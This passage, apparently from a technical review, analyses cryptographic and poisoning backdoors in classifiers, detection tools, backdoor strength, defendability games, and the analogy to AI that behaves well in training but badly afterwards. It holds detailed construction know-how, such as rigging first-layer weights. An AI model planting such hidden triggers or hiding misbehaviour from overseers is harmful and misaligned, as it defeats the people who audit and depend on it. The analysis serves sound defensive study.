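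Three trigger-inversion tools were tested. The average gap between the share of backdoored models flagged and the share of reference models flagged was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, with an overall average of 0.12. FeatureRE mostly flagged every model or none. Each setting had only ten models of each kind, so a tool that flagged models at random 30% of the time would show an average gap of about 0.16. The results are therefore consistent with chance, but also with a modest ability to detect backdoors. UNICORN's gap reached 0.50 in two of the nine settings.

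### Is the noisy reference a fair comparison?

Eggen and colleagues object that the theorem compares the backdoored model with the original plus noise, which honest suppliers don't normally add. The theorem therefore shows at most that a backdoored model looks like a noisy one. Bogdanov and colleagues make a similar objection to the obfuscation theorem.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noise is too weak to change the classifier's decisions, so the reference model is as clean as the original and any sound detector must pass it. If they are right, a detector that flags the backdoored model must also flag a clean one. In their tests, the reference and the original agreed on 97.2% to 99.97% of images.

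The argument is valid, but it might not matter to a defender. If almost nobody publishes models with added noise, a detector that flags every such model catches the backdoor and raises few false alarms. The argument is stronger if the noise is weak enough to pass for something ordinary, such as the rounding that developers use to make models smaller. Neither paper tests whether a defender can recognise the noise in trained weights.

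Eggen and colleagues add that the proof depends on ReLUs, which many newer networks have replaced. This objection seems less serious, because ReLUs matter for carrying the signal from one fully connected layer to the next, and the tested ResNet-18 and ViT models have only one such layer. The reduction to sparse PCA also concerns the weights and does not depend on the activation function.

### Do the tested models meet the theorem's conditions?

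A bigger problem is that the experiments don't meet the theorem's condition. The theorem requires θ/k to be well below √(log d/m), where k is the number of non-zero entries in s, d is the number of features entering the layer and m is the number of altered neurons. For ResNet-18, with 512 features and 10 altered neurons, that limit is about 0.8. The experiments used values from 419 to 1,164.

Choudhary and colleagues reply that the ratio does not increase systematically with d, which they consider compatible with a requirement about what happens as d grows. But with 10 altered neurons and a ratio of 419, the limit would reach that ratio only in a layer with more than 10^762,000 features.

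At these settings, the secret component of a typical neuron's weights is roughly four to seven times as long as the noise meant to hide it. A defender who has the original weights, perhaps because the attacker started from a public model, could subtract them and see that the changes to all ten neurons point in nearly the same direction. Detection is harder without the original weights, because the trained weights have structure of their own, but the theorem does not guarantee secrecy in either case.

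In the experiments, the attacker searches for a pixel change that moves the features as far as possible and builds s from the resulting movement, so the direction isn't random. Choudhary and colleagues argue that it is still unpredictable because different starting points for the search lead to different results. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about an optimiser and doesn't follow from the hardness of sparse PCA.

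### Accuracy as a clue

The paper summarises the accuracy loss as 1.5 to 8.5 points, but its full results range from 0.2 to 9.1. The noisy reference loses at most about 0.2 points. A defender can therefore often tell the backdoored model from the reference just by measuring accuracy for the ConvNet and ResNet-18.

On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 references averaged 86.8% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the backdoored models averaged 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3. If both distributions are roughly normal, rejecting every model below 85.5% would catch about 95% of the backdoored models and about 2% of the references, an advantage of more than 0.9, compared with 0.12 for the specialised tools. The backdoored models would then fail even the weak definition, in which the defender sees only averages. The theorem's guarantee rules out such a gap, which confirms that these models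 lie outside the range where the guarantee applies.

A real buyer doesn't have the reference, so an accuracy of 78% might just mean the supplier trained the network badly. The low accuracy is a useful clue to a bank that has agreed on a target, or to someone who knows what similar networks achieve. The clean ResNet-18 of Eggen and colleagues, for instance, reached 94% on CIFAR-10, although it was pretrained on a large image collection.

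Fine-tuning provides another clue that a model is backdoored. After a single pass over about 730 clean images, the accuracy of the backdoored ResNet-18 for house numbers rose from 85.2% to 92.9%. An honestly trained model would be unlikely to improve that much that quickly. The attacker could recover most of the accuracy by fine-tuning the model before publishing it, but its weights would then no longer follow the distribution in the theorem.

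The backdoor is much harder to notice in the ViT. The model lost 0.2 to 1.4 points, which a buyer could easily attribute to ordinary variation between training runs. If this kind of attack becomes a practical threat, it will probably be in large networks like this one, where small changes to the last layer do little harm.

### Using directions the network already has

Eggen and colleagues, also writing in May 2026, derive the key from the trained network. Any network that can distinguish deer from horses must have a direction in its features that separates them. The attacker finds this direction by fitting a linear classifier to the features of the two classes. They then keep the largest tenth of its entries, set the rest to zero and rescale the result to length 1 to get the key ν.

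The attacker trains the classifier with an extra layer W just before the output. Afterwards they replace W with (L/σ)·W, where σ² is the variance of the layer's weights and L is a matrix chosen so that

LLᵀ = σ²I + θννᵀ

If the weights were independent and normally distributed, this would give them exactly the spiked covariance of the ReLU construction. The attacker then multiplies the extra layer into the output layer, so the finished network has the standard architecture. Finally, the attacker searches for a small pixel change that pushes images of one class along ν and into another class.

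This backdoor has no proof of undetectability. The 2022 proof requires normally distributed weights and a random secret direction, but here the weights come from training and the direction comes from the data. Eggen and colleagues accept that a strong defender might know θ and could estimate ν. With ten classes there are only 90 ordered pairs, so someone with labelled images could compute an approximate key for each. Since the key is hardly secret, the attacker relies instead on the defender being unable to tell whether someone amplified one of these directions or training made it strong.

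Eggen and colleagues conjecture that for some settings no practical test can tell whether a model's weights hide a key. Trained weights already vary much more in some directions than in others, and nobody has a formula for how much variation is normal. They restrict the claim to defenders who can't train clean models for comparison. A defender who could train 20 networks on the same task would at least learn how strong the deer–horse direction usually is.

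The strength they used, θ = 0.1, may also be too high for the conjecture. They recommend a small θ, but the weights in a newly initialized 512-by-512 layer usually have a variance of about 1/512 or less. If training leaves that variance roughly unchanged, θ = 0.1 multiplies the variance along the key by 50 or more.

The tests covered 16 pairs of classes, using ResNet-18 and ViT on CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images. The attack succeeded on 85% to 100% of the altered images. But in nine of the 16 cases, the same pixel change also fooled the clean model more than half the time, which means that much of the effect came from ordinary adversarial examples. In the clearest result, from a ViT that classifies blood cells, the pixel change made the clean model mistake one type of white cell for another 0% of the time, compared with 89% for the backdoored model. Clean accuracy fell by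 up to 9 points for ResNet-18 and up to 3 for ViT, so a drop in accuracy can hint at the backdoor here too.

Neural Cleanse detected none of the 16 backdoors, but it is poorly suited to this attack because it looks for a patch that works on every image, while the attack only has to redirect a single class.

Eggen and colleagues also tried to disable the backdoors by pruning (removing little-used weights), clipping the largest weights, and adding random noise to the weights. They limited each method to a loss of about 5% in clean accuracy, and they report that none of them neutralised the attack without making the model unusable. The attack's success rate stayed high in most cases, but some of their figures contradict the general claim. For one pair of blood cell types in ResNet-18, clipping cut the success rate from 90% to 54%, compared with 49% for the same trigger on the clean model, while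 accuracy fell only from 97% to 96%. For a pair of tissue types, clipping cut the success rate from 88% to 35%, compared with 27% on the clean model.

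## Whether the key gives a power that others lack, and how long it lasts

Snoogle's key is worth selling only if customers can't fool the classifier just as well without it. They might often be able to, since many of the pixel changes that Eggen and colleagues tested also fooled the clean model, which has no backdoor.

### Backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues measure what the key adds with a ratio they call backdoor strength. They define it for collisions, which are pairs of different inputs that a network maps to almost the same output. This reverses the usual adversarial example, where a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. If M is the network and z is the key, which its holder adds to an input, then

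strength = (smallest ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ that an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest ‖M(x + z) − M(x)‖ for any input x)

where ‖·‖ is the distance between two outputs. The outsider may choose both inputs and needs only one good pair, but the key has to work on every input, so the comparison favours the outsider. If the outsider's best pair has outputs 0.1 apart and the key always brings them within 0.001, the strength is 100. If the strength is below 1, the outsider does better than the key holder.

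For a backdoor that flips labels, the natural equivalent is the smallest change an outsider needs, divided by the change the key makes.

### Beating the Fourier backdoor without its key

Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues that the random-features backdoor, which relies on the CLWE problem to hide its key, has a strength below 1.

The paper doesn't give their argument, but the formula for the features suggests one. Each neuron takes the cosine of a randomly weighted sum, so raising a single input entry by 1 shifts the angle in each cosine by a different random amount, often most of a full turn. The new features are almost unrelated to the old ones, so the new label is close to an independent random draw. Unless one label dominates among inputs changed this way, an outsider should find a change that flips the label within a few tries. The outsider's change affects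 one entry and has a length of 1, while the key in the earlier example with 10,000 inputs changes ten entries and has a length of 6.3.

This seems to contradict the claim by Goldwasser and colleagues that their backdoor needs far smaller changes than natural adversarial examples, which need changes of about √d. But the √d comes from a general theorem that a random input very probably lies within about that distance of the boundary of any non-trivial classifier. It is an upper limit on the change an outsider needs, and a much smaller change may be enough on a particular network. The change made with the key can therefore be far smaller than √d and still be larger than the outsider's. The claim holds when the key is compared with the general estimate, but it doesn't show that the key gives its holder an advantage on this network.

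Another of their arguments still holds. If an honest training method produced networks in which no efficient attacker could find adversarial examples, an undetectable backdoor in such a network would give its owner a power no one else had, because any attack that worked only on backdoored networks could also be used to detect the backdoor. Random Fourier features don't appear to meet this condition. Goldwasser and colleagues allow the trainer to set the output weights with a certifiably robust method, but that method protects only against small changes in the features, and in this network a small change in the input can change the features completely.

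### Planting a vector that the first layer cancels

Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor and proved that it is strong. Their network takes a list of n whole numbers, such as pixel values. The first layer multiplies this list by A, a table of standard normal random numbers with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes A. People often use random tables like this to shrink data because they roughly preserve the distances between inputs.

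A dishonest trainer first picks the key z, a random list of n entries that are each +1 or −1. The trainer then draws each row of A from the normal distribution restricted to rows whose product with z is almost zero, and does everything else honestly. One way to draw such a row is to take an honest row and shift its entries just enough to cancel the product. With n = 10,000, each entry typically shifts by about 0.01, while the entries themselves are typically around 1 in magnitude.

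For example, the row (0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.4) and the key (1, −1, 1, 1) have a dot product of 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0. For the input (10, 20, 30, 40), the row gives 5 + 24 + 9 + 16 = 54. Adding the key changes the input to (11, 19, 31, 41), and the row still gives 5.5 + 22.8 + 9.3 + 16.4 = 54.

The same cancellation happens in every row of A, so Az is almost zero and A(x + z) = Ax + Az is almost equal to Ax. The later layers therefore receive almost the same numbers as they do for x and produce almost the same output. The key holder can also add a larger multiple of z, which changes the input more and increases the small error Az in proportion.

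### Hiding from tests with unlimited time

Honestly drawn tables also have vectors like z, so the trainer's advantage is knowing one of them. There are 2ⁿ lists of +1s and −1s. For any one list, a random row's product with it falls within κ√n of zero with probability about 0.8κ when κ is small. The expected number of lists that work for all m rows is therefore about 2ⁿ(0.8κ)ᵐ, which stays above 1 until κ falls to roughly 2^(−n/m).

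Their procedure does slightly favour some tables. A table with twice as many suitable vectors is twice as likely to come up, compared with an honest draw. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the number of suitable vectors varies little between tables. It follows that no test's advantage can exceed a constant times

√((m/n) · log(n/m))

plus a term that is tiny when m is large. This is statistical undetectability: the limit applies to every test, including one with unlimited computing time, and it doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

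The sum-of-squares test that works against the ReLU backdoor comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit here, so the limit is nearly exact. Each rigged row has almost no variation in one of n directions, so the total sum of squares is lower by about m on average.

Suppose n = 10,000 and m = 100. The average total is 1,000,000 for an honest table and about 999,900 for a rigged one, but the standard deviation is about 1,400. This test's advantage is of order √(m/n) = 0.1 before constants, and direct calculation gives about 0.03. The upper limit on any test's advantage includes the logarithm and is about 0.2 before constants.

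A repository that pooled its results for one trainer would need about 2,000 models of this size to reach error rates of 5%. The advantage is still not negligible, so the backdoor does not meet the 2022 definition of undetectability, even though it withstands tests that the definition does not cover.

The trainer also needs a new key for each model. If 100 models of this size shared a key, their first layers would provide 10,000 rows almost exactly at right angles to z, enough to calculate z with ordinary linear algebra.

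### Why outsiders can't find collisions

The proof shows that any outsider who can find two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with almost the same output can also solve a lattice problem. Bogdanov and colleagues require the later layers to be "bi-Lipschitz", meaning that they neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than fixed factors. The two inputs must therefore already be close after the first layer, so A(x₁ − x₂) is almost zero. The difference x₁ − x₂ is then a list of whole numbers, not all zero, that A maps almost to zero.

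Earlier work showed that finding such a list for a random normal table is hard if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Bogdanov and colleagues name the assumption in their abstract as Learning With Errors (LWE), of which CLWE is a continuous version. Rigged tables are so close to honest ones that an outsider who succeeded reasonably often on rigged tables would also succeed reasonably often on honest ones.

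The key works on every input, whereas the theorem rules out efficiently finding even one comparable pair without it. Its lower bound on the strength is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

where β accounts for distortion in the later layers. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the strength grows with 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Dividing by √(nm) = 1,000 leaves about 10²⁷ if there is no distortion.

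This guarantee weakens quickly as the network gets deeper. The theorem's networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small number, commonly 0.01, instead of setting them to zero. Each leaky ReLU layer can reduce the guaranteed strength by a factor of 100. Ten layers would cut it from 10²⁷ to about 10⁷, even if the weights caused no distortion.

Computer arithmetic also limits the key's strength. To reach the theoretical strength, the key's product with each row has to be about 10⁻²⁸, but rounding the weights to the common 32-bit format would by itself raise it to around 10⁻⁶. The key holder would still be far ahead, because for lists that contain only −1, 0 and 1, the best efficient algorithm that Bogdanov and colleagues cite gets the products down only to around √m, or 10 in this example.

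Since m = 100 is small for lattice cryptography, an outsider with good lattice software might beat the theorem's bound at this size, but would probably do far worse than someone with the key.

### The clothing images and the search for collisions

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey images of clothing in ten classes. Their network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to place similar images close together. The first layer is a fixed table that reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The researchers also made the images greyer so that adding the key would not push any pixel past black or white, and accuracy then fell to about 86.5%.

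They added a scaled-up key to the images so that the change would be visible. In their example, the embeddings of an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer than those of two different ankle boots. They report that they can make the distance between an image and its altered version orders of magnitude smaller than the distance between other images of the same class, depending on how much they relax statistical undetectability.

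The theorem is almost uninformative for a network of this size. Since n/m is only about 3, the formula gives a strength of 8.4/448, or about 0.02, before constants. The crude estimate of the detection advantage, √(m/n), is 0.57. The experiment shows that a network with this unusual design can learn a simple task and that the key works, but the researchers left the detection risk at this size for later work.

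In a second experiment, the researchers looked for collisions in a single layer with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. They planted a key and ran three search algorithms that didn't have it. With 10 outputs, the key gave a product of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the best search reached 0.03. For all three output sizes, the key's product was between 100 million and a billion times smaller than the best search's.

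These keys were much stronger than the theorem allows for tables of this size. Honest tables would almost never have a vector that good, so someone with unlimited time could find the planted one and know that the table was rigged. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could detect this, but their evidence is fairly thin. They checked that the rows still looked normally distributed, but removing the variation in one direction out of 100 would hardly affect that. They also tried LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, on up to 50 inputs. It recovered the key only when the planted product was extremely small. They expect rounding errors to stop LLL on larger inputs, but an outsider could use higher-precision arithmetic. They did not report trying stronger lattice algorithms.

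### Collisions are not chosen labels

The proof requires a fixed first layer of normally distributed random numbers, and most image classifiers don't have one. Training the layer even slightly would weaken the key. With 10,000 inputs, randomly changing each weight by one millionth would raise the key's product with a row of weights from almost zero to about 0.0001.

The theorem doesn't cover complete classifiers either. To choose among ten labels, a network has to reduce its features to ten scores. That step can create new collisions, and the proof allows no compression after the first layer, so the experiment used embeddings.

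If the bank attached an ordinary classifier to such a network, using the key on an application would usually leave its label unchanged. Snoogle could alter every number in an approved application and expect it to stay approved, but it couldn't use the key to turn a refusal into an approval. Anyone can find two different applications that get the same label, but only the key holder can make their embeddings almost identical. This matters for a system that compares embeddings directly, for example to decide whether two photos show the same person.

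Even there, the key holder can't choose what the altered input looks like, since they can only add multiples of one random pattern. Bogdanov and colleagues say that collisions could cause false or missed matches in sensitive systems, but they leave open whether an attacker can get stronger control. A signature backdoor already provides stronger control, but its verification circuit is visible unless the attacker obfuscates it.

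### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A guarantee that depends on a hard problem lasts only as long as the problem stays hard. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a 1999 conjecture on which computer scientists had based many other results. The ETH concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n on–off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names settings for three switches, and at least one of the three must hold. Under the ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT would need time that grows exponentially with n. The new algorithms take 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n.

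None of the backdoors described so far assumes the ETH. The signature backdoor relies on one-way functions, the Fourier backdoor on hard lattice problems, and the ReLU backdoor on the planted clique conjecture. Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm breaks them, and a running time of 2^o(n) can still be far larger than any polynomial. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that the refutation doesn't establish that P equals NP. If P equaled NP, one-way functions wouldn't exist, and the signature backdoor would fail along with most of cryptography.

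The new algorithms don't help much when these problems are rewritten as 3-SAT puzzles either. Someone could write the search for a 128-bit password this way, but the puzzle would need a variable for each intermediate bit in the hash calculation, probably tens of thousands. An algorithm whose running time is slightly better than exponential in that number could easily be slower than trying all 2¹²⁸ passwords. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only for puzzles with more than 10^10,000 variables.

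Lattice problems did lose some evidence that they are hard. *Mind the Gap?* used the ETH to show that no 2^o(n) algorithm can find a lattice point whose distance from a given target is within a certain constant factor of the minimum. That conclusion no longer follows. But the backdoor proofs allow the solver a much larger error, which grows with a power of the dimension. This makes the problem easier, so the old result never showed that this version was hard.

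The planted clique conjecture also seems unaffected. A large planted clique can already be found in about n^(log n) steps by checking small groups of people, so the conjecture only rules out finding one in polynomial time.

The refutation probably matters more for how much confidence such assumptions deserve. People trusted the ETH largely because decades of effort had failed to break it, and much of the case for the hardness of lattice problems and planted clique also rests on failed attempts.

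### The attack on HAWK

An attack from July 2026 involved mathematics closer to that behind backdoor keys. HAWK was a digital signature scheme and a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview helped find a way to recover HAWK's secret signing key with less computation.

HAWK starts with a highly regular lattice and disguises it. van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed that knowing a suitable hidden symmetry of the lattice would speed up key recovery enough to halve the number of security bits. Straznickas and Weis (2026) used such a symmetry, which Claude helped supply, to reduce key recovery to finding shortest vectors in lattices of about half the original dimension. For HAWK-512, the estimated number of operations fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many to carry out. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack's public code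 recovers a key for the much smaller HAWK-256 in under four hours on a 96-core server.

In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says the attack showed that this specific design was less secure than hoped, not that the underlying mathematics had failed. HAWK can still be secure with larger parameters, but they make it too inefficient to compete, and the team withdrew it. According to the article, the attack did not expose a weakness in the standardised schemes.

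The attack directly affects backdoor keys only if Snoogle used HAWK to sign its backdoor instances. The general theorem for signature backdoors still holds, because it works with any strongly unforgeable scheme. The Fourier backdoor and the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues rely on different lattice problems. They also use unstructured random numbers, so there is no obvious way to adapt an attack that exploits a symmetry.

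An attacker who chose a signature scheme that turned out to be weak would have trouble recovering, though. Snoogle can't issue new keys, as a company that signs its software could, because the verification key is inside a classifier that the bank already has.

### If lattice problems fall

A fast quantum algorithm for general lattice problems would do much more damage, and researchers have twice announced one. A commentary in Security Boulevard (2024) reported that its author withdrew the first claim after two people independently found a bug. The commentary had already argued that lattice cryptography needed much more analysis before anyone could be confident in it. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes the second claim, from August 2026. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry refuted it by proving that the algorithm itself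 could not work, so correcting the analysis would not make it work.

If a later attempt succeeded, old backdoors would fail in different ways. The Fourier backdoor would lose its proof of undetectability, so a bank that had kept a copy of Snoogle's classifier might be able to show that someone had rigged the weights and recover the key from them.

With the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, outsiders might learn to find collisions as good as the key's, and the key would then give its holder no special power. The bank still couldn't reliably tell whether anyone had planted the key, because that part of the theorem doesn't depend on lattices. Finding a collision wouldn't prove that someone had, since honest tables have collisions too.

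## What an attacker gives away by using the key

Until Snoogle uses its key, the bank has only the classifier to examine. Once Snoogle "cleans" a customer's profile, the bank has a backdoor instance in its records, and the customer has a copy. The proofs of undetectability assume that the defender has no backdoor instances, so a backdoor that no efficient test can find may become easy to find after someone uses it.

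### What one instance reveals

If the key is a pair of glasses, anyone who sees the wearer can get the same pair. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes SentiNet, a tool that automates this kind of copying. It finds the part of an image that most affects the label, then checks whether copying that part into other images changes their labels.

Goldwasser and colleagues call their random-features backdoor "highly replicable" because subtracting an original input from its altered version gives the key s. The customer always has both versions. The bank may too, since customers who pay for a cleaned profile have probably been refused before, and the refused application is still on file.

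The bank wouldn't know which applications to compare, but if it has the weights and knows about this type of backdoor, it can test the difference between every pair. For the true key, ⟨g, s⟩ is close to a half-integer in every neuron. For the difference between two ordinary applications, it comes within 0.01 of a half-integer at most 2% of the time, so the chance of a match in each of 100 neurons is at most about 10⁻¹⁷⁰. A single matching pair would show that someone had rigged the weights, which no efficient test could have shown before Snoogle used the key.

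Without the originals, the bank would need several instances. In the earlier example, the key changes 10 of 10,000 entries, typically by about 2 each. If honest entries have a standard deviation of 1, averaging 20 instances reduces the random variation to about 0.22 per entry, and most of the ten altered entries would stand out.

Subtraction reveals the key of Bogdanov and colleagues in the same way. Anyone who thinks they have found it can check with two queries, by comparing the model's outputs for the suspected key and for an all-zero input.

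A single application that uses the checksum backdoor doesn't reveal the secret bits, but an outsider can still reuse its signs. The checksum depends only on the signs of the entries, so any application with the same signs also passes. Matching them would typically require flipping the signs of about half the entries in another application, far more than the key holder has to flip.

A signature works for only one application, and seeing it doesn't help anyone sign another. But a signed application can still expose the backdoor, even to a bank with only black-box access. If the bank changes any bit of the application, the signature becomes invalid and the classifier returns to its ordinary answer, a refusal. An ordinary borderline application would hardly be that sensitive to every bit. If the bank has the weights, a valid signature also shows that whoever made the application has the signing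 key that matches Snoogle's classifier. A pair of glasses used as a trigger wouldn't identify the keyholder in this way, because anyone who had seen the glasses could copy them.

### Selling the key or selling instances

Bogdanov and colleagues warn that a key holder could sell access to the hidden control. The seller could hand over the key or, as Snoogle does, keep it and sell individual backdoor instances.

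A buyer who has the key can use it without limit and resell it, and might also carelessly expose it. If each of 50 buyers has a 2% chance of leaking the key, there is a 64% chance that at least one does.

Selling single instances avoids this only if the instances don't reveal the key. With the random-features backdoor, Snoogle's first customer could work out the key and start a competing service. With a signature backdoor, Snoogle could sell thousands of cleaned profiles and remain the only supplier. But Snoogle has to process every application itself, and a customer who corrects a typo afterwards invalidates the signature.

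Someone selling the key may need to convince a buyer that it works before handing it over. Bogdanov and colleagues propose using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that they know a secret without revealing it, to prove who trained a model. A seller could use the same method. Bogdanov and colleagues expect such proofs to be practical for their backdoor because checking the key only involves running the model on two inputs.

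### Learning the rule from observed uses

When an attacker has planted a backdoor by poisoning, a defender may be able to learn the whole trigger set from examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the secret rule that separates backdoor inputs from others affects training only through the labels of the poisoned data. Then the training procedure must have learned the rule from those labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and learn the rule about as well.

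Poisoning can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn, such as a check for a valid signature. Kaneko's theorem doesn't apply to the signature and random-features backdoors, because in those attacks the attacker edits the model or tampers with its random numbers.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a backdoor instance if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned backdoor instances, the attacker's models distinguished new backdoor instances from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy. The defender's models, trained on the same number of labelled examples, reached 85% to 93%.

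The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the products, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Both sides stayed at chance, about 50%, on new sequences, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so this experiment shows the limits of ordinary training more than the hardness of the rule.

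In practice, the defender's main difficulty is getting examples. Kaneko also tried using a trigger-inversion tool to collect them for backdoors that required up to ten secret phrases to appear together. With one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, but with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. So an attacker who rarely uses the key keeps some protection, even if the rule is easy to learn.

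### A game about recognising a backdoor instance

Kaneko's models responded to backdoor instances with a fixed hostile sentence, so a defender could see when the backdoor had been triggered. The bank sees only "approve" or "refuse". From one application and the complete classifier, it has to work out whether an honestly trained classifier would have given the same answer.

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) models this problem as a game. The game concerns a class F of functions that label each input 0 or 1, such as all neural networks of a certain size.

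1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A referee draws an input x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from F. It must give x* the opposite label from f, and it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of the distribution.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a new random input x, or f* with x*.
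5. The defender reads the function, draws as many labelled examples from it as they like, and accepts or rejects the input.

The defender wins by accepting x or rejecting x*, so a defender who guesses wins half the time. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Christiano and colleagues call x* the "trigger", although it is a complete input and therefore a backdoor instance.

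The attacker must commit to f before x* is drawn, so that f cannot be tailored to x*. Suppose that each function in F returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that returns 1 only on x*, and an f* that returns 1 only on some other random input. Switching from f to f* would then change the output at x* from 1 to 0. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function with one special input, together with a different input on which it returns 0. No method could distinguish the two cases better than chance, even though this class is about as simple as a class can be.

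The random draw makes the game less realistic, because Snoogle chooses which applications to alter. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a related game in which the attacker can choose particular inputs but not the distribution. The reverse is true in the first game, so neither is simply harder for the defender.

### The VC dimension threshold

With unlimited computing time, the result depends on how flexible the function class F is. One measure of this is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that functions in F can label in every possible way. For example, functions that split a plane with a straight line and label the two sides differently can give three points in a triangle all eight combinations of labels, but they can't give any four points all 16, so their VC dimension is 3. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly similar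 to the number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a commentary from the Alignment Research Center, where the research began.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where ε is the fraction of inputs on which the two functions may disagree and d is the VC dimension. The best possible winning probability is between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that it never falls below a half. If d = 1,000 and the functions may disagree on one input in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time. If they may disagree on about one in a thousand, with the same d, an attacker can prevent the defender from doing better than chance.

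The attacker uses d points that the classifiers in F can label in every possible way. Reversing the label of one point gives another ordinary classifier in F, so the defender has no reason to suspect it.

When ε is small, the defender can win by voting:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the suspect function. In the example, that is 200,000 inputs.
2. From these labels alone, predict the label of the input in question. A known method does this with an error rate of at most 5dε, here 0.5%.
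3. Repeat with new samples and take a majority vote.
4. Reject the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's label.

Each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an input on which f and f* disagree. Most of the votes therefore come from data that f would have labelled the same way, and they predict the label f would give x*.

A bank could approximate this by training several new classifiers on ordinary applications labelled by Snoogle's classifier. They would probably learn its usual lending rule and ignore the low-order bits that hold a signature, so they would reject many of the applications that Snoogle's classifier approves because of the backdoor. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because Snoogle could choose applications that the new classifiers also get wrong. But it suggests that a backdoor that is very hard to find in a model can be fairly easy to notice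 when someone uses it.

ARC is more cautious about the problem that motivated the research, which uses backdoors as a model of an AI system that behaves well during training and badly when it recognises that training is over. In that problem, the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour aren't drawn at random, and training new copies might produce the same behaviour again.

### Defenders with limited computing time

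The prediction method in the proof can take exponential time. If F is efficiently PAC learnable, an efficient defender can use a learning algorithm instead. Efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability means that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in F from random labelled examples, with any desired accuracy and confidence. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class can be efficiently defended if ε is below a suitable polynomial limit.

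Some classes can be defended without being learnable. One consists of 2ⁿ functions with random outputs, which programs compute by looking them up in a shared random table. No efficient algorithm can learn such a function from examples. But almost certainly, any two of them disagree on around half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, and the defender can win by accepting every input.

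For general circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key K, and releases an obfuscated version of it as f. After learning x*, the attacker "punctures" K, producing a key that can be used to compute the function everywhere except at x* and that reveals no usable information about the output there. To make f*, the attacker writes a program that uses the punctured key and returns the wrong output at x*, then obfuscates it.

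The defender can't tell f from f* because both are indistinguishable from a third program, which contains the punctured key and the correct output for x*. This program behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in one stored bit, and either value of that bit looks equally random to someone who has only the punctured key. An efficient defender who has the complete model and the one input that activates the backdoor therefore can do no better than guess whether the model is f or f*.

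The original function in the proof has unpredictable outputs, which would make a loan classifier useless, so the proof doesn't show that a bank's classifier could hide its backdoor instances this well. ARC notes that a defender who knew K could easily detect the change, so records of how someone built the model could help a defender detect a backdoor.

### Why decision trees are easier to defend

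Decision trees show that a defender can sometimes recognise a backdoor instance much faster than they could learn the function. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about individual bits of the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after k different questions receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. To change the label of x* but of few other inputs, the attacker has to put x* at a leaf reached after many questions.

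The defender only has to count the tests that the decision tree applies to an input. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a permitted error rate of 1%, the rule of Christiano and colleagues rejects any input that goes through 17 or more tests. In a tree without a backdoor, each leaf that deep receives less than one input in 100,000, so 1,000 of them together receive less than 1%. The guarantee requires f and f* to disagree on fewer than one input in 10 billion.

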